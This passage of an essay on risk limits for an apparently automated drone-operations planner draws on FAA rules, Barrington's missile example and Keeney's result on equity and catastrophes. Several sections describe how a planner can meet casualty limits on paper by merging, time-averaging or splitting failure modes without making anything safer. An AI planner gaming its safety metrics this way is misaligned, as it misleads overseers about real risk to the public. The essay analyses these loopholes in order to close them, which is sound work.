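A planner can also lower the figure by merging failures. The FAA's guidance shows that the conditional casualties of a merged event are a weighted average:

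(expected casualties from *F*₁ + expected casualties from *F*₂) ÷ (probability of *F*₁ + probability of *F*₂).

Plan E's fault has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and contributes 0.01 expected casualties. Suppose the control link also has a harmless fault with a probability of one in 1,000 per year. If the planner groups both under "control-link faults", the expected casualties given a fault are 0.01 ÷ (10⁻⁸ + 0.001), or just under 10. This grouping brings Plan E within all three limits without changing how any drone flies.

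Averaging over time has the same effect. Suppose a rocket is equally likely to fail at any moment of a 100-second flight phase. A failure would injure 0.05 people on average during the one second when the rocket is over a town, and nobody at any other time. The average injuries per failure are half the limit over the whole phase (0.0005), but 50 times the limit during the second above the town.

The FAA tries to prevent this by asking operators to calculate the figure for intervals of one second or less, unless they can show that a longer interval captures the risk of several casualties. It groups failures by how the vehicle would respond before any safeguard acts. It also expects at least 300 simulated failures per mode and interval, and 75% confidence that the figure is below the limit. These requirements restrict how an operator can group failures, though judging which failures are similar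 still takes some discretion.

Splitting failures as finely as possible doesn't work either. In a fully specified scenario, the conditional figure is the number of people hurt. A limit of 10 would then forbid any plan that could conceivably lead to an accident injuring 11 people, however improbable that accident is. The anonymous message about deadly radio signals would ground the fleet again, because the failure it describes would kill eight billion people.

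A designer might respond by having the rule ignore failure modes below some probability, such as 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The rule would then ignore the message's threat, at 10⁻⁹, but still count plan E's fault, at 10⁻⁸. But the planner can divide the fault into twelve failure modes, one for each month. Each has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the rule ignores all of them and plan E passes.

Barrington illustrates his objection to ignoring small probabilities with two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, but may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he may not fire it. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people inside and one with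 101. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.002, so she may ignore both and fire, even though the expected number of deaths is the same as for Boris's missile.

The FAA avoids this problem because its definition of "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't depend on probability. A failure is foreseeable if a methodical assessment of the whole system would identify it, and the FAA does not accept brainstorming as a substitute. Plan E's software fault therefore counts as foreseeable even if the planner divides it by month. The anonymous message probably doesn't, because nobody would arrive at it by examining the drones' parts and functions. However, the conditional limit does not apply to any failure the assessment misses.

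An unconditional limit on large accidents doesn't depend on how anyone groups the failures. Under plan E, the probability of more than 100 casualties in a year is 10⁻⁸ whether the planner lists one fault, twelve, or a merged category. A cap of 10⁻⁹ on this probability would forbid plan E in every case. It would also cover failures missing from the list, if the estimate allowed for them. But it would permit the same disaster at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which the conditional limit would not. A designer worried about disasters therefore has a reason to use both limits, and to have someone other than the planner list the failures.

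### Sharing risk and avoiding large accidents

The per-person cap forces the planner to spread an expected total of 0.01 over at least 10,000 people. The conditional limit restricts how many of them a single failure can hurt. Plan D satisfies both limits, but the preferences behind them can conflict when a designer has to rank plans. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that a preference for equal risks conflicts with a preference for avoiding catastrophes.

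Two people are enough to show why. Suppose the planner can put all the risk on the night watchman or share it between him and the flower seller, and that their risks are independent:

| Individual risks | Nobody hurt | One hurt | Both hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchman 100%, flower seller 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% each | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The expected number of casualties is 1 under both plans. Anyone who wants equal risks prefers the second plan, but only that plan can hurt both people.

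The same holds for smaller risks. If the watchman's risk is *p*₁ and the flower seller's is *p*₂, the chance that both are hurt is *p*₁*p*₂. For a fixed total, this product is largest when the two risks are equal. Let one casualty count as 1 and two casualties as *d*. The average score, where lower is better, is then

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + (*d* − 2)*p*₁*p*₂.

Sharing the risk improves this score only if *d* is below 2, meaning that two people hurt together count as less than twice as bad as one. Someone who especially wants to avoid large accidents sets *d* above 2, and putting all the risk on one person then scores better.

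How much this matters depends on the size of the risks and on whether one accident can hurt both people. Suppose the total is 0.01 and *d* is 4, as it is when the score is the square of the number of casualties. Putting all the risk on the watchman scores 0.01. Sharing it equally scores 0.01005 if the risks are independent, so even a slight preference for equality would justify sharing. If the only possible accident hurts both people, sharing scores 0.02. If a falling drone could hit either of them but never both, sharing would score 0.01 and the conflict would disappear. A designer who puts both an equality term and a penalty for large accidents into the planner's reward therefore needs to know how the accidents depend on each other to set the weights.
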